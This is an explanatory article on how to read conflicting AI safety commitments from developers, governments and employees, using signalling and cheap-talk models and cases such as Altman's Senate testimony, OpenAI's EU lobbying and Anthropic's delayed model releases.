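# Conflicting statements about AI safety commitments: what companies, regulators and legislatures say, what binds them, and how to read the differences

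## Safety commitments and the ways in which messages about them conflict

A safety commitment is a statement that an actor will, or will not, do something in future to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build AI systems have made many since 2023, such as commitments to test a model before release or to halt work on one that proves too dangerous. Governments and legislatures also make commitments when they promise to supervise the companies or write duties into law. Binding rules cover only part of the subject, so investors, customers, voters and other governments have to judge what will happen largely from what these actors say.

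Mixed signals are two or more messages, from one actor or from actors whom others expect to speak together, that support incompatible expectations about its conduct. A chief executive and the same company's lobbyists send mixed signals if they take opposite views on regulation. Two rival companies that do so only disagree, because others don't expect them to speak together. Rivals can create that expectation on a single subject, as Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google did in September 2026 when, as Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, all four endorsed a potential pause in AI development.

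### Who speaks, and in what kind of text

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) or Anthropic (which makes Claude), that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some laws define the term by computing power and revenue. Executives speak publicly for a developer, and staff also comment on it, sometimes critically. The Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a post calling for a pause, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Regulators are public bodies that apply the law to companies. Heads of government set policy and direct those bodies, but in most systems they need a legislature to create new legal duties.

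These actors put their commitments, or what look like commitments, into eight main kinds of text.

| Text | What it is |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | A company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and for what it will do if it finds them |
| Joint pledge | A list of undertakings that several companies or governments endorse together, usually without legal force |
| Essay | A signed argument in which an executive or employee sets out personal views |
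| Testimony | What a witness tells a legislature, aloud or in written answers |
| Prospectus | The document in which a company offering shares describes its business and its risks to investors |
| Guidance | A regulator's explanation of how it reads a law and means to apply it |
| Bill | A proposed law that a legislature has not yet passed |
| Statute | A law that a legislature has passed |

### What counts as a commitment

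Five invented sentences about a safety test show how commitments differ from other statements. "We will not release a model that fails our test for help with biological weapons" is a commitment, because the speaker is stating what it will or won't do. "Our next model will pass the test" is a prediction; if the model fails, the speaker was wrong but broke no promise. "We want nobody ever to build a weapon with our models" is an aspiration, with no act or date that anyone could check. "Congress should make every developer run the test" is a policy proposal, because the speaker is asking someone else to act. "We run the test before each release" is a report of present practice, which may be true or false but doesn't commit the speaker to running the test next year.

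A safety commitment must also have safety as its purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the company would release an open source model that summer. This was a promise about future conduct, but it was not a safety commitment, because the reason he gave was that people should build on American technology. A statement can have conditions and still be a commitment. It may even contain an exit clause, which is wording that lets its author suspend, weaken or rewrite it.

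In practice, speakers shift from one kind of statement to another, as in the written answers that followed the same hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Senator Brian Schatz asked whether OpenAI maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under the Biden administration. The reply, under Altman's name, was that OpenAI "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of AI technology". This loosely describes OpenAI's practice without renewing or withdrawing the pledges. Schatz then asked about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a joint pledge from the Seoul summit of May 2024. OpenAI answered that it "remains committed to fulfilling" them, which is an explicit commitment. But when he asked whether the company would keep to them under its planned corporate structure, OpenAI again said that it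 prioritizes safe development. When he asked whether it would commit to regular public disclosures, it cited its "long track record of transparency".

The wording of this answer is not evidence that OpenAI had either abandoned or renewed its pledges to the White House.

### Five kinds of conflict

People who speak for the same institution may contradict each other. The US government, for example, has sent conflicting signals about how seriously it takes the dangers of AI. President Donald Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", ABC News reported, while his administration evaluates some companies' models through a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

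Messages can conflict when one speaker tells different audiences different things. Olson pointed to Anthropic, whose leaders believe their product might destroy humanity. In September 2026, observers expected the company to file within days for a share sale worth $100 billion. It offers investors a message about growth while warning the public about the danger.

The easiest conflicts to document are between a speaker's earlier and later statements. Such a change isn't necessarily wrong, since people learn and the technology changes. But anyone who relied on the earlier statement needs to know whether it still holds.

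A company's conduct conflicts with its statements when, for example, it promises to publish test results with every new model and then releases one without them. A company can also cite its conduct to support its statements. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a question about the motives behind the companies' warnings in September 2026 by saying that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

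Finally, two statements may appear to conflict when they actually concern different conditions or different laws. For example, a developer can consistently say that it would pause if its competitors did and that it is training its next model at full speed, as long as its competitors have not paused. The same can be true of statements made by two officials, to two audiences or on two dates, and of a promise and an act.

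### A test for apparent conflict

Two statements conflict only if no single course of conduct could satisfy both. For a commitment, that means the speaker's own conduct, but for a policy proposal it means the conduct of whoever would carry it out, so the test is whether a legislature could pass laws that fit both. It helps to write down first who would do what, when, and on what condition, because an apparent conflict often comes from a condition that a headline left out.

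By this test, the two American messages conflict less than they seem to. They differ more on the reasons for worry than on what officials will do, since a government can check models for dangerous skills even if its president thinks talk of extinction is a hoax. Anthropic can likewise sell shares while describing the same dangers to investors and the public. Its statements would conflict if, for example, it told investors that nothing would slow it down but told the public that it would stop when the evidence required it.

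Whether a company would benefit from the rules it proposes also has no bearing on whether its statements are compatible. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quoted, thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surely sincere in proposing new rules, and also that the rules "would be good for his business over the long-term". David Sacks, a White House adviser, was harsher, concluding that the companies are attempting "regulatory capture", meaning that they seek rules to protect themselves. Both men may be right that Anthropic would benefit.

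Vague statements pass the test too easily. Almost any law is compatible with a wish for "sensible regulation", a phrase Altman used in 2025, so a pass means little unless each statement is specific enough to rule something out. The test also does not measure sincerity, because insincere statements can be consistent with each other.

### A worked example: Altman and OpenAI on regulation

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that government intervention would be "critical" to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models. In the same opening statement, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, he said that the United States "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. This wording is tentative, and he did not specify the threshold in the statement.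 He was firmer elsewhere in the hearing, where he proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Five weeks later TIME published documents about OpenAI's dealings with the European Union. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had argued for lighter duties under the draft AI Act, which placed stringent requirements, including traceability and human oversight, on systems it classed as "high risk". Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 to voice concern that general purpose systems would fall into that class, and the company followed up in September with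 a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote there of the model that preceded ChatGPT, but it conceded that people could put the model to high-risk uses.

In the white paper, OpenAI asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have made generative systems high-risk if their output could falsely appear to be human work, and to rely on the Act's labelling duty instead. It also asked that providers be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first undergoing a long official assessment. Finally, it sought exemptions for certain uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions.

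The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted the disputed amendment and set a separate, shorter list of duties for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. The outcome did match the request, but Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to reduce the burden on large providers, and the documents do not show whose arguments persuaded the legislators.

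Perrigo presented this as a conflict between messages to different audiences, with Altman calling for regulation in public while OpenAI resisted it in private. But the requests in the documents were made at least eight months before the Senate testimony. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features at the only 2023 meeting the article describes, on 31 March. Altman also objected to the Act publicly. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of it and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, a warning he later withdrew.

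Legislatures could satisfy both the licensing idea and the white paper. The United States could license models above a high threshold while the EU declined to treat every general purpose model, including GPT-3, as high-risk by default. The two proposals concern different laws and quite possibly different models, and to that extent the conflict is only apparent.

Altman's broader calls for global regulation are harder to classify, because they were too vague to conflict with anything in the white paper. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, saw a clear inconsistency. He said OpenAI asked "Please regulate us" and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone suggested making those measures the legal minimum. His criticism has some merit, because OpenAI did appear to offer its own precautions as a reason to keep its systems out of the high-risk class. OpenAI told TIME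 that European policymakers had asked for its comments, and that the draft had since "evolved substantially".

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) summarised his message as a warning that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous". Altman was responding to the committee's chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, who had asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He then talked about data, chips and infrastructure, and said that standards set too early made him nervous. According to the committee's record, Schatz asked shortly afterwards whether self-regulation was sufficient, and Altman answered "No". He said that some policy was good, but that "as I have learned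 more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that it could go too far.

Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from Altman's in 2023, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a "notable shift in posture". In a comment that thezvi reproduced in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Peter Wildeford recalled that in 2023 Altman had wanted an agency that could "take that license away", and concluded that he had switched position.

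Altman's 2025 statement on prior approval seems to conflict with his earlier one on licensing. A licence that a company must hold before it releases a model is a form of prior approval, so only a licensing law too light to be called "heavy handed" would satisfy both statements. Altman described no such law in 2025. He preferred that industry work out the standards and that government adopt them afterwards, and his remark about having learned more comes close to admitting that he had changed his position. The conflict does not extend to regulation in general, since at the 2025 hearing he also called some guardrails necessary and agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should follow risk.

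It is less clear why he moved. The guess in thezvi's post is that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". His audience had also changed. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and Schatz, a Democrat, said he did not think anybody even on his side was proposing "European style preapproval". Altman might well have given the same answer whether he had honestly changed his mind or was adapting to his audience, so nobody can tell which from the transcript alone.

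OpenAI broke no promise by taking these positions. Altman's recommendations to Congress and the company's requests in Brussels for changes to a draft law were policy proposals, which can conflict without breaching a commitment. They suggest which rules the company will favour, but its preferences have shifted. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and ABC News reported that month that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation and independent testing of the most powerful models before release.

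## What makes a statement informative: cheap talk, costly signals and several audiences

A safety commitment can be as hard to interpret as Altman's 2025 answer on prior approval, because companies may make it whether or not they mean it. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in the cases of job applicants and governments. Their models specify fairly exactly when a message should change its audience's beliefs.

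### How far a message should move belief

Call a sender sincere if it intends to do what it says. (A sincere sender may still break its promise later, when keeping it has become more expensive.) An observer who hears a commitment wants to know how likely it is that the sender is sincere. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the answer. In its odds form the rule is:

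*odds of sincerity after the message = odds before it × (probability that a sincere sender would send it ÷ probability that an insincere sender would send it)*

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. A ratio above one raises the odds, one below one lowers them, and a ratio of exactly one leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a one in four chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that a developer would halt training if its tests found a danger. The developer then announces that it takes safety very seriously. Every developer would announce this, whether or not it would halt training, so the probability of the announcement is 1 in both cases and the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 3, however often the developer repeats the announcement.

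Now suppose the developer lets an outside laboratory test its models and publish the results without the developer's permission. If 60% of sincere developers would agree to that and only 10% of insincere ones, the ratio is 6, and the odds become 6 to 3, or a probability of two thirds. These percentages are invented, and real observers can only guess at them. But the rule does show that the most important guess is how often an insincere company would have done the same.

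Refusing to sign a routine pledge can be more informative than signing it. If 98% of sincere developers and 90% of insincere ones would sign a joint pledge, a signature raises the regulator's estimate of the probability that a developer is sincere from 25% to about 27%. A refusal lowers it to about 6%, because refusals are five times as common among insincere developers.

### Costs that differ between senders

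An insincere sender won't send a message that costs it more than it gains by being believed. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, modeled this for employers who can observe an applicant's education but not their productivity. In his example, each worker in one group produces goods worth 1, and each worker in the other produces goods worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a less productive worker *y*, counting time and effort as well as money, and a more productive worker *y*/2.

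Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** units of education belongs to the more productive group, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. A less productive worker will skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, that is, if *y\** exceeds 1. A more productive worker will acquire it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly and confirms the employer's belief. At a threshold of 1.5, for instance, getting the education would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25, compared with the wage of 1 that either could earn without it.

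Education makes nobody more productive in this example. It is informative only because it costs the more productive workers less, which Spence called the critical assumption. If it cost both groups *y*/2, all the workers would study up to the threshold of 1.5 and the employer would learn nothing, however much they had spent. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no more information and makes the more productive workers pay more.

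A costly signal is a statement or act that would hurt an insincere sender more than a sincere one, either immediately or when the sender backs down. The size of a company's safety budget is therefore a poor measure of how much the budget reveals about the company's sincerity. A large research team may not be a costly signal if a rich company could employ one and ignore its findings. Giving the outside laboratory the right to publish is a stronger signal, because it would hurt mainly a company with something to hide.

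Spence chose to study job applicants partly because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. AI companies, by contrast, address the same governments and customers year after year, so they have a reputation to lose, and their statements usually put some of it at risk.

### When free talk is still worth hearing

Cheap talk is a message that carries no direct expense or penalty, whether or not it is true, and does not bind the sender. It can still be believable. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm that wants to put her in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so the firm can ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm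 learns nothing from her claim to high ability, because she would make it either way.

It can always be rational for listeners to ignore cheap talk and for speakers to babble in return. Farrell and Rabin thought this outcome absurd when the parties share a language and have no motive to deceive. In their view, people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

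Most relations between companies and regulators lie between Sally's two situations, since a developer doesn't want a catastrophe but would like lighter oversight than its regulator would choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses such cases and shows that, in equilibrium, a better-informed sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' preferences, the more informative their communication can be.

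An example shows why coarse messages can be credible when precise ones are not. Suppose a developer knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants to allow the model a level of freedom equal to its safety score, while the developer wants 0.1 more. If the regulator took precise figures at face value, the developer would add 0.1 to each. If the regulator subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the developer would add 0.2, and so on.

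Suppose instead that the regulator listens only for "low" and "high", and that the developer says "low" when the true value is below 0.3. The regulator's best estimate is then the midpoint of each range, 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A developer whose model is at 0.2 wants 0.3. It gets 0.15 by telling the truth and 0.65 by lying, and it can't exaggerate by a smaller amount. Since 0.15 is closer to what it wants, it tells the truth. In general, if the developer wants *b* more freedom than the regulator would grant, the cutoff is 0.5 − 2*b*. The cutoff reaches zero when *b* is 0.25, and from there on nothing the developer says is informative.

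Vagueness is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. A company whose interests differ somewhat from its regulator's may be unable to say anything precise that the regulator should believe, even when it is trying to be honest. The economist Jeremy Stein adapted the model to the US Federal Reserve and found that the Fed could make credible claims about future policy, but not completely precise ones.

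### One statement, two audiences

A frontier developer rarely speaks to a regulator alone, since investors, customers and staff also read what it publishes. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the simplest model of this situation. A sender knows which of two states of the world is true. Two receivers each choose an action based on what they believe, and the sender cares about both actions. Messages are free to send, and nobody can verify them.

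Suppose a company knows whether it will race, developing its models as fast as it can, or hold back. If regulators believe it will hold back, they give it a reward worth 3. If investors believe it will hold back, they penalise it. The penalty is 4 if the company will actually race, perhaps because it needs more capital soon, and 2 if it will hold back. If both audiences expect it to race, it gains and loses nothing.

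In private, both companies promise regulators that they will hold back, which is worth 3 to either company if the regulators believe it. They tell investors that they will race, which avoids the penalty. Each audience hears the same message from both companies, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither audience learns anything.

A public promise to hold back reaches both audiences at once:

| | Reward from regulators | Penalty from investors | Net result of promising to hold back |
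|---|---|---|---|
| Company that will race | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Company that will hold back | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The racing company now loses 1 by lying and gets zero by admitting that it will race, so it prefers to admit it. The other company gains 1 by telling the truth. Both audiences can therefore tell the companies apart from the public statement, although it is as free to make as the private ones were. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because each audience keeps the sender honest with the other. Their general condition is that, in each state, the sender must do better by being honest than by lying when the effects on both audiences are added together. For the company that will hold back, honesty is worth 3 with regulators and −2 with investors, a total of 1. For the racing company, it is worth −3 with regulators and 4 with investors, also a total of 1.

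The result depends entirely on the difference between the two penalties. If investors penalized both companies by 2, both would publicly promise to hold back, and if the penalty were 4, both would say they were racing. Real investors may not have the preferences this result requires.

The investors must also keep believing the public statement. A racing company would like to promise restraint in public and then reassure its investors in private that it will race. Investors should ignore the reassurance, because a company that will hold back would also like to give it. If they believe it anyway, the racing company keeps the reward of 3, escapes the penalty, and no longer has a reason to be honest in public.

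A private statement can be more credible than a public one. Suppose that any developer gains 1 if its regulator knows its true plans, because mistaken oversight would get in its way, and loses 2 if investors think it is holding back. The developer will tell its regulator the truth in private. But a developer that plans to hold back would gain 1 and lose 2 by saying so in public, so it will claim to be racing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. One of their examples is a negotiation between heads of state, in which playing to the public may reduce the talks to posturing. They also proved that a sender with reason to be honest with each audience separately has reason to be honest with both together, though the reverse is not always true.

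Silence can be better still for the sender. In the first example, suppose regulators already give the company the benefit of the doubt and investors already assume it will race. The two audiences can have the same information and still act differently because they fear different mistakes. A company that says nothing definite then gets 3 and loses nothing, whichever kind it is, whereas it would get 1 or zero by being honest. An evasive reply to a senator would have this effect, although a company may also be evasive because it hasn't decided.

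### Four ways of paying for credibility

When cheap talk fails to inform, a sender can attach a cost to the message. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a state's leader can do this. Leaders tie their hands by creating a cost that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, typically one imposed by their own public. They sink costs by incurring them at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

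Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs as the difference between commitment and signalling. Tying hands gives the sender a new reason to keep its word, while a sunk cost only shows how much the sender already cared. Tied hands are therefore a better guide to what a company will do in two years, when it may face different pressures.

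Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the costs arise and in whether they depend on what the sender does later. Tied hands impose costs later, and only if the sender backs down. Sunk costs arise immediately, whatever the sender does afterwards. The other two combinations give two more mechanisms. Installment costs arise later, whether or not the sender follows through. Reducible costs arise immediately, but the sender can offset them by following through. For example, someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable if their bags are already packed, because part of the work of leaving is done.

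Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of following through | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
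| Sunk costs | At the outset | None | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | None | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the outset | Offsets the cost | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

A public commitment to test models binds a company only if somebody will notice a missed test and penalize the company for it. The reasoning about interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, is presumably that the research is worth more to a developer that later uses it for the checks it promised.

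The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well, but not sunk costs, which are the same whether or not the sender backs down. A sunk cost can distinguish sincere senders from insincere ones only if it is smaller for the sincere senders, as in Spence's example, or if sincere senders gain more from being believed.

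Real acts also tend to combine several mechanisms. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance an installment cost. A developer's testing laboratory could be analyzed the same way, with the building as a sunk cost and salaries as installment costs. Part of the outlay is also reducible, because the laboratory makes each promised test cheaper to run. The press release that announced the laboratory may also tie the company's hands a little.

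### Anthropic's delayed release of Claude

One of the three case studies in the CSET brief covers what companies signal when they develop and release large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued that by holding Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. They classed the delay as an installment cost. Toner co-wrote the brief for CSET while she was also a director of OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor.

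Amodei has since given his own account on a podcast, as NDTV reported in February 2026. He said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude 1 before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and held it back because releasing it could have set off a race in which companies skipped safety checks. Claude 1 came out in March 2023, and by this account Anthropic had by then lost the lead in the market.

The case only partly fits the category of installment costs. A company that withholds a product loses sales each month it waits, but it can end those losses at any time by releasing the product. Quek argues that receivers should discount installments that a sender might abandon, unless something else, such as tied hands, holds the sender to its plan. Anthropic also did not attach the delay to any definite promise, and the delay shows at most what sort of company it was in 2022.

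Outsiders had difficulty observing even that. A company that holds back a finished model looks much like one that has no finished model or is still fixing a bad one. Nobody knows how much revenue Anthropic gave up by delaying Claude, and the claim that the delay lost Anthropic its lead comes from its own chief executive. An observer in 2022 who could not tell whether Anthropic was holding back a model or did not have one ready should have changed their view of the company very little.

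Anthropic's April 2026 decision to withhold another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public was much easier to see. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and tests, for a model it did not plan to release broadly. It gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare for the model's skill in cyberattacks. But potential customers also learned from the publicity that Anthropic had built its most capable model yet, and even a company with no interest in safety might have accepted some lost sales in exchange for that attention.

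Fortune has described Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world, so its early caution evidently did not ruin it. Amodei told the magazine that the founders had no idea at first how they would make money. If that is true, they can hardly have planned their restraint as an investment, but Amodei has a stake in how people see the company's motives.

A signal can be informative even when the sender profits from it. In Spence's model, productive workers acquire education because they profit from it, and it still signals their productivity. Commercial benefit makes a company's act uninformative only if an insincere company would have profited just as much from the same act. That is plausible for a well-publicised decision to limit access to a powerful model, and less so for a quiet delay that let a competitor take the market. However, outsiders would find the quiet delay harder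 to verify.

CSET acknowledges part of the problem, noting that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official may see a sacrifice where the company sees an ordinary business decision, or may overlook a sacrifice the company has made.

### Sending several signals at once

The brief calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signaling" and warns that the effects can reinforce or contradict each other. Compatible messages from government and company leaders can make a commitment more credible. A single message can also affect different audiences differently. When the US government signals its support for "democratic AI", meaning AI designed with human rights and privacy in mind, it shows commitment to those values. It also risks charges of hypocrisy and a breach with partners whose values differ.

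Bayes' rule shows when a second message that agrees with the first adds evidence. If two signals each have a likelihood ratio of 2, and the sender, whether sincere or insincere, decides on each separately, the ratios multiply to 4. If the second signal merely follows from the first, as when a chief executive repeats the company's press release, the ratio stays at 2. Ten statements from one communications department may therefore provide no more evidence than one. Confirmation from an outside body that had to risk something of its own to give it would add much more.

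The ratios of contradictory signals are also multiplied. If a sincere company is twice as likely as an insincere one to make a pledge, but half as likely to take a certain action, the ratios of 2 and 1/2 cancel out and the observer's original estimate doesn't change. Usually, though, a pledge that is easy to make has a ratio much closer to 1 than an action that requires a real sacrifice, so the action affects the estimate more.

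### How people read costly signals

All these models assume that receivers notice costs and revise their beliefs accordingly. Quek tested whether people do this in four experiments with 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Every participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four mechanisms and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, for example, X had already borne the cost and could not recover it. In the tied-hands version, X would bear the cost only if it failed to carry out its threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely.

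| Mechanism | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High-cost threats were more credible than free ones under three of the mechanisms. With installment costs, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.147). This is a problem for the Claude case because it suggests that people discount costs spread over the future. Low costs increased credibility only when they were reducible. Under the other mechanisms, threats with a cost of 2 were rated slightly less credible than free ones, though this difference could also be due to chance. A modest sacrifice for safety may therefore not make a company more credible.

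Even a costless threat seemed credible to 54% of those who read about one in the sunk-cost experiment. Ratings for costless threats also ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, although the cost was zero in each. That 1.34-point spread is larger than the 0.85-point effect of a high sunk cost, so the wording of the scenario probably mattered at least as much as the cost.

In an earlier study, from 2016, Quek had people play a signalling game. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal did carry information. But receivers gave way equally often with and without it.

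The participants were members of the public judging imaginary states, and a regulator who studies one company for years may judge better. But Quek cites research by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon in which a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much as a national sample did.

Quek did not name the countries in his experiments because he wanted to remove the effects of reputation and prior belief, so the experiments cannot show how strong those effects are. People who hear from OpenAI or Anthropic already have opinions about them. Observers with different prior beliefs will reach different conclusions from the same evidence, even if they follow Bayes' rule perfectly. For example, the developer that lets an outside laboratory publish its test results sends a signal with a likelihood ratio of 6. A critic who begins at odds of 1 to 20 ends at 6 to 20, or 23%.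 An admirer who begins at 2 to 1 ends at 12 to 1, or 92%. Both have correctly raised their estimates, but the gap between them has grown from 62 percentage points to 69.

They may also disagree about the ratio. If the critic thinks that half of insincere developers would accept outside testing for publicity, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the critic's estimate rises only from about 5% to about 6%. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture implies a ratio close to 1 for the companies' calls for regulation.

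## Who can commit an AI company

An AI company is made up of thousands of people, and most of those who talk about its plans have no power to decide them. Spence's job applicant and Fearon's head of state, by contrast, decide for themselves what to do next.

Legally, a company can act only through people. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts their boards of directors in charge of their business. Directors decide together, normally by majority vote, so what one director says in an interview does not commit the company. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, and leaves most decisions to them.

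Officers and other staff can bind the company if they have actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is power that the company has given someone, either expressly or through the job it assigned. Apparent authority exists when the company's own behaviour leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has such power; the person's own claim to have it isn't enough. If a company lets its sales director sign contracts for years, a customer can usually hold the company to the next one she signs, even if the board has secretly told her to stop. Most researchers have neither kind of authority over the release of a model.

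An observer should ask whether the person making a statement may speak for the company, whether the statement obliges the company to do anything, and who could later change the decision. Altman could speak for OpenAI when his written answer to the Senate in 2025 described the company as "committed" to the Seoul pledge. But a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and the senators gave nothing. Altman or his board could have changed the policy the next day, subject to any applicable statutes and the law on misleading statements.

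A paying customer is in a stronger position. If OpenAI had signed a contract to supply a model by a certain date, the customer could have sued over a delay. So a company may be more firmly bound to release a model than to hold it back.

### What each speaker can bind and reveal

A board resolution against releasing a model binds every officer until the board repeals it, which a majority can do at its next meeting. Outsiders can learn from it what the company has decided, but little about the model, since directors depend on managers for information. A board's power in practice also depends on people who have no vote. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how he returned five days later, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity.

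A chief executive's announcement that the company will delay a model is good evidence about the next few weeks, because the chief executive can order the delay. It is weaker evidence about the next several years, because chief executives change their minds and a successor who didn't make the promise can decide differently. A signed essay, such as Amodei's, may not even state company policy.

A safety officer has only the power that the company delegates. Some can only advise, while others must sign off on a model before its release and can block it until the board or chief executive changes the rule. Their statements are valuable mainly because they have seen the test results and know what resources the safety staff received. When Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, quit in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged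 the criticism and said of the remaining work that "we are committed to doing it", but he named no action or date. Leike knew how the company had treated his work, but only Altman could still change it.

Lobbyists may speak for the company, usually about what the law should be. Their positions on particular bills can reveal differences that don't show in general statements. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) reported that the two companies recommended similar federal regulation but had backed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic's version required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a less demanding version. Endorsing the bill did not oblige either company to arrange such tests if it failed.

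Researchers and departing employees can rarely bind the company to anything, but they may know more about its models than the people who can. Three episodes from 2026 show how much an outsider can learn from these researchers and employees.

### The employees' letter

People of nearly every rank signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter of July 2026. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to create tools to regulate the pace of AI development, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). It does not ask for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories did not want a pause, only the ability to have one if necessary.

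*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made on 28 July, which has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Infobae gives a higher total of 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

Executives like these can influence how fast their own companies train models. In the letter, though, they asked a government to act, so it is a policy proposal and would not oblige either company to slow down even if every employee had signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed the letter as companies, so it now represents their official positions, but it is still a request to the government and not a promise by either company.

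The letter is also weak evidence of dissent. An engineer takes little risk by signing something that the chief executive has signed, although the anonymous signatures suggest that some people still saw a risk. The letter doesn't show what most staff think, either. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September from the company's prospectus, so the 533 signatories were about a tenth of Anthropic's staff. The others may have disagreed or just not got round to signing.

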